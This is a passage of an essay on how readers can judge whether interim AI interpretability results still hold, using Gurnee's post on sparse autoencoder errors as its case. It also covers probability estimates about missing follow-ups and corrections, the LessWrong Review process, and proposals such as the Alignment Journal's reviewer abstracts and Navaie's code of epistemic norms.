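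Giglemiani and colleagues, trainees at LASR Labs, also provide some indirect evidence in their work on synthetic activations. They repeated their test with SAE reconstructions as targets. On average the output changed fastest at step 41.5, compared with 41.1 for real activations and 52.5 for random ones. They concluded that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations, with a small systematic shift. This measurement differs from Gurnee's, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reconstructions are wildly abnormal.

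Step 6 does not apply, because Gurnee's result never became an arXiv paper. The step would have helped with Redwood's injury classifier and the 2023 SAE paper, since both teams weakened a claim in the abstract between versions.

The reader can also rerun the code, which Gurnee published as a modified version of Joseph Bloom's SAE library. Research code often stops working within a year or two because the software it depends on has changed, so an error message isn't evidence against the result. Coding agents can now do much of the repair work. But Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original gap, so a successful run of Gurnee's code should again give ratios of 2.2 to 4.5, and the reader might wrongly conclude that the claim still held. To test the claim, the reader would also have to change the baseline, an idea they would get from the comments.

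### What is left of the claim

The measurement is still valid if quoted with the caveat that the comparison was with random changes equally likely to point in any direction. "Pathological" is much too strong a word for the average error, at least in GPT-2 Small. It is still unclear whether some layers have a real problem.

The broader claim that SAE errors are systematic has held up better. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a simple linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, which would be impossible if the errors were pure noise. This doesn't show that the errors are unusually harmful, which was the more alarming claim in Gurnee's post.

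Gurnee also recommended that researchers report KL divergence when they evaluate SAEs. The measure they often used instead depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so it may not reflect large changes in the probabilities of all the other tokens. SAEBench, a shared set of tests for SAEs, now includes KL divergence, although there is no evidence that Gurnee's recommendation was the reason.

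A good KL divergence score has turned out to be weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part stays frozen during training. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on KL divergence. A version that could adjust its directions slightly came close to the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them.

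The post has a misleading title and no correction or sequel, but it still contains a sound measurement and a sensible recommendation. Working this out takes perhaps an hour, mostly spent reading Lee and Heimersheim.

### What silence and a missing notice are worth

Readers often find no follow-up to an interim result and no notice that the work was corrected or abandoned, and have to decide how much that means. Two short calculations help, though all their inputs are invented because nobody has measured the real rates.

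Suppose that 60% of projects eventually produce a paper, and that 80% of those papers appear within 18 months of the interim report. Out of 100 projects, 48 have a paper by then, 12 will have one later and 40 never will. A reader who finds nothing at 18 months is looking at one of the remaining 52, so the chance that a paper is still coming is

12 / (12 + 40) = 23%

The longer a project has been silent, the stronger the evidence that it won't produce a paper. If 95% of the eventual papers are out after three years, only 3 of the 43 projects still silent at that point (7%) will produce one.

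This assumes that the reader finds every paper that exists, but papers are easy to miss when their titles and first authors change. Suppose the reader finds only three-quarters of them, or 36 of the 48 that exist at 18 months. Then 64 projects seem silent, but 12 of them already have a paper and 12 more will get one. The chance that a seemingly silent project has a paper or will have one is therefore 24 out of 64, or about 38%. Searching more thoroughly can matter as much as waiting another year.

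For notices, suppose that 30% of reports have a serious flaw, and that authors add a notice to 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 reports, 9 are flawed and have a notice, 21 are flawed and have none, and 70 are sound. The chance that a report without a notice is flawed is

21 / (21 + 70) = 23%

Before looking for a notice, the reader should have put the chance at 30%. Finding none brings it down by only seven points. (The two answers are both 23% by coincidence.)

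| Share of flawed reports that get a notice | Chance that a report without one is flawed |
|---|---|
| 17% | 26% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 90% | 4% |

The 17% in the first row is the share of scientists in Rohrer and colleagues' survey who had made their loss of confidence public, though forum authors may behave differently. Unless authors correct most of their errors, the lack of a correction on a post is only weak evidence that its result is right.

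An independent retest is much better evidence than the absence of a notice. Suppose somebody retests the 91 reports without a notice, catches 80% of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one. About four flawed reports would pass along with the 70 sound ones, so a report that passed would have roughly a 6% chance of being flawed. The 80% is invented, like the other figures, and would be too high for a retest that only reran the original code.

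### What the LessWrong Review reaches

The forum has one regular process for returning to old posts, the LessWrong Review, which LessWrong's team compares to peer review. It runs each winter and covers posts from the previous calendar year, which are one to two years old when people assess them.

The Review has three phases:

1. For two weeks, users cast preliminary votes. A post with two positive votes moves on.
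2. For about a month, users write reviews. A post needs at least one to reach the final vote.
3. For two weeks, users vote on how valuable each post was.

Stronger votes take disproportionately more points. According to *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the round for 2024 posts, a vote of strength 1 takes one point, strength 4 takes 10 and strength 9 takes 45, which fits the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n. Each user has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 of strength 4. One user complained that only very active readers know enough posts to use all their points, which gives those readers more influence.

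Most posts drop out early, as the figures in *Voting results for the 2024 Review* show.

| Stage | Posts from 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 14% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4% |
| Chosen for the "Best of LessWrong" page | 50 | 1% |

Only 94 people wrote reviews, though the team had asked each user to spend about half an hour nominating posts and to write two short reviews. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* gave these instructions, and the team reused them for the 2024 round. The team also directs extra effort at the most popular posts, with a separate call for *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*. A trainee's interim report that drew two comments in 2024 had almost no chance of a review.

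The selection also favours posts that people still like. Users nominate a post because they think it was important, so nobody nominates one that was wrong and forgotten. A commenter on the announcement argued that this makes the Review a poor way to find falsehoods, and suggested an "anti-review" of posts that were popular at first and later proved false or confused. Another user replied that comparing a post's original score with its Review result already gives such a list. That works for popular posts, but a post could also get a low result because nobody remembered it.

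Critics also have a reason not to review a post that has no reviews, because the first review qualifies it for the final vote even if the review is critical. A user proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards qualification. But LessWrong displays a review with a score of 10 or more whenever it features the post, so a good objection can appear with a winning post for years.

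Gurnee's post was eligible for the review round that began in December 2025. Lee's retest had been online for 15 months by then, so a reviewer could have linked to it in one sentence. The Alignment Forum version of the post showed no review in April 2026, two months after the round's results, but that version also leaves out most of the post's other comments.

A good review, when one exists, can be a reader's best source. Sharkey's assessment of the 2022 SAE report identifies mistakes that most readers would have missed. But each post is eligible for only one round of review, so if someone finds a flaw in the third year, readers have to learn about it some other way.

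### Proposals for making status visible

By early September 2026, the planned Alignment Journal had a board of senior editors and was inviting selected authors to submit papers. It intended to open submissions to everyone in October.

The journal's most relevant idea is the reviewer abstract. For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes one to three paragraphs for potential readers, covering the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. The journal's founders argue that reviewers spend hours on a paper but the public learns only that it was accepted. Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they find the abstract unacceptable.

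The founders tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, offering reviewers $100 per abstract. They had worried about quarrels with authors, but Alignment Journal reports very few. The journal also wants reviewers to use these abstracts to alert readers when the code or data needed to reproduce a paper isn't available. One sentence from a reviewer about the choice of baseline in Gurnee's post would have helped a great deal.

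However, the journal is unlikely to review that kind of work. Its editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. They reject interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Submissions must normally already be preprints, which excludes most forum posts.

The scope statement includes a call for more negative results and explicitly covers refutations of published results, but it doesn't mention plain replications, which the founders had at first left out. A counterexample to a claimed guarantee would fit this scope well, but Lee and Heimersheim's retest, which depends on one small model, probably would not.

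A reviewer abstract also reflects what the reviewer knew when the journal accepted the paper. If somebody finds a flaw two years later and the journal doesn't revise the abstract, the abstract will be as out of date as the paper.

Navaie's 2026 paper on epistemic norms proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, several of which would make a result's status easier to see. Authors would report null and negative findings, label conjecture clearly, and have a working system for corrections, such as a public list of known issues and a policy on errata. They would also keep a "living uncertainty register", a list of what they don't know, updated as evidence comes in.

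Gurnee's post contains half of such a register. It lists an unsuitable baseline and several other possible explanations, each specific enough to test. It lacks a later entry recording that Lee and Heimersheim tested the baseline in September 2024 and that the gap mostly closed.

To see whether the code is practical, Navaie had eight alignment papers scored from 0 to 2 on each principle. The scorers' agreement was κ = 0.79. The statistic κ adjusts for agreement by luck:

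κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0.79 means the scorers agreed on about 90% of their scores, if chance would have produced agreement half the time. People can evidently apply the rubric consistently, though eight papers is a small test. That doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right. Scores for the uncertainty register were close to zero in every area of research, even though alignment papers usually discuss their limitations in the text.

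Navaie also recognizes that the first researchers to adopt the code could be at a disadvantage. A team that publishes a running list of its doubts may look less reliable than a rival that has the same doubts but doesn't publish them. Navaie therefore looks to institutions to start adoption. Venues, funders and laboratories could apply the scoring rubric, and a training programme that funds extensions could presumably do the same.

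AI could make some of this checking cheaper. The Alignment Journal intends to let reviewers use language models freely and may give them a report from a specialized AI review service, at $30 to $50 per paper. Its team is also developing its own peer-review tools. These tools are for reviewing manuscripts, and no public project seems to be using AI agents to rerun the experiments in old interim reports. Posts with public code would be the obvious place to start, but an agent told only to reproduce Gurnee's figures would probably report success.
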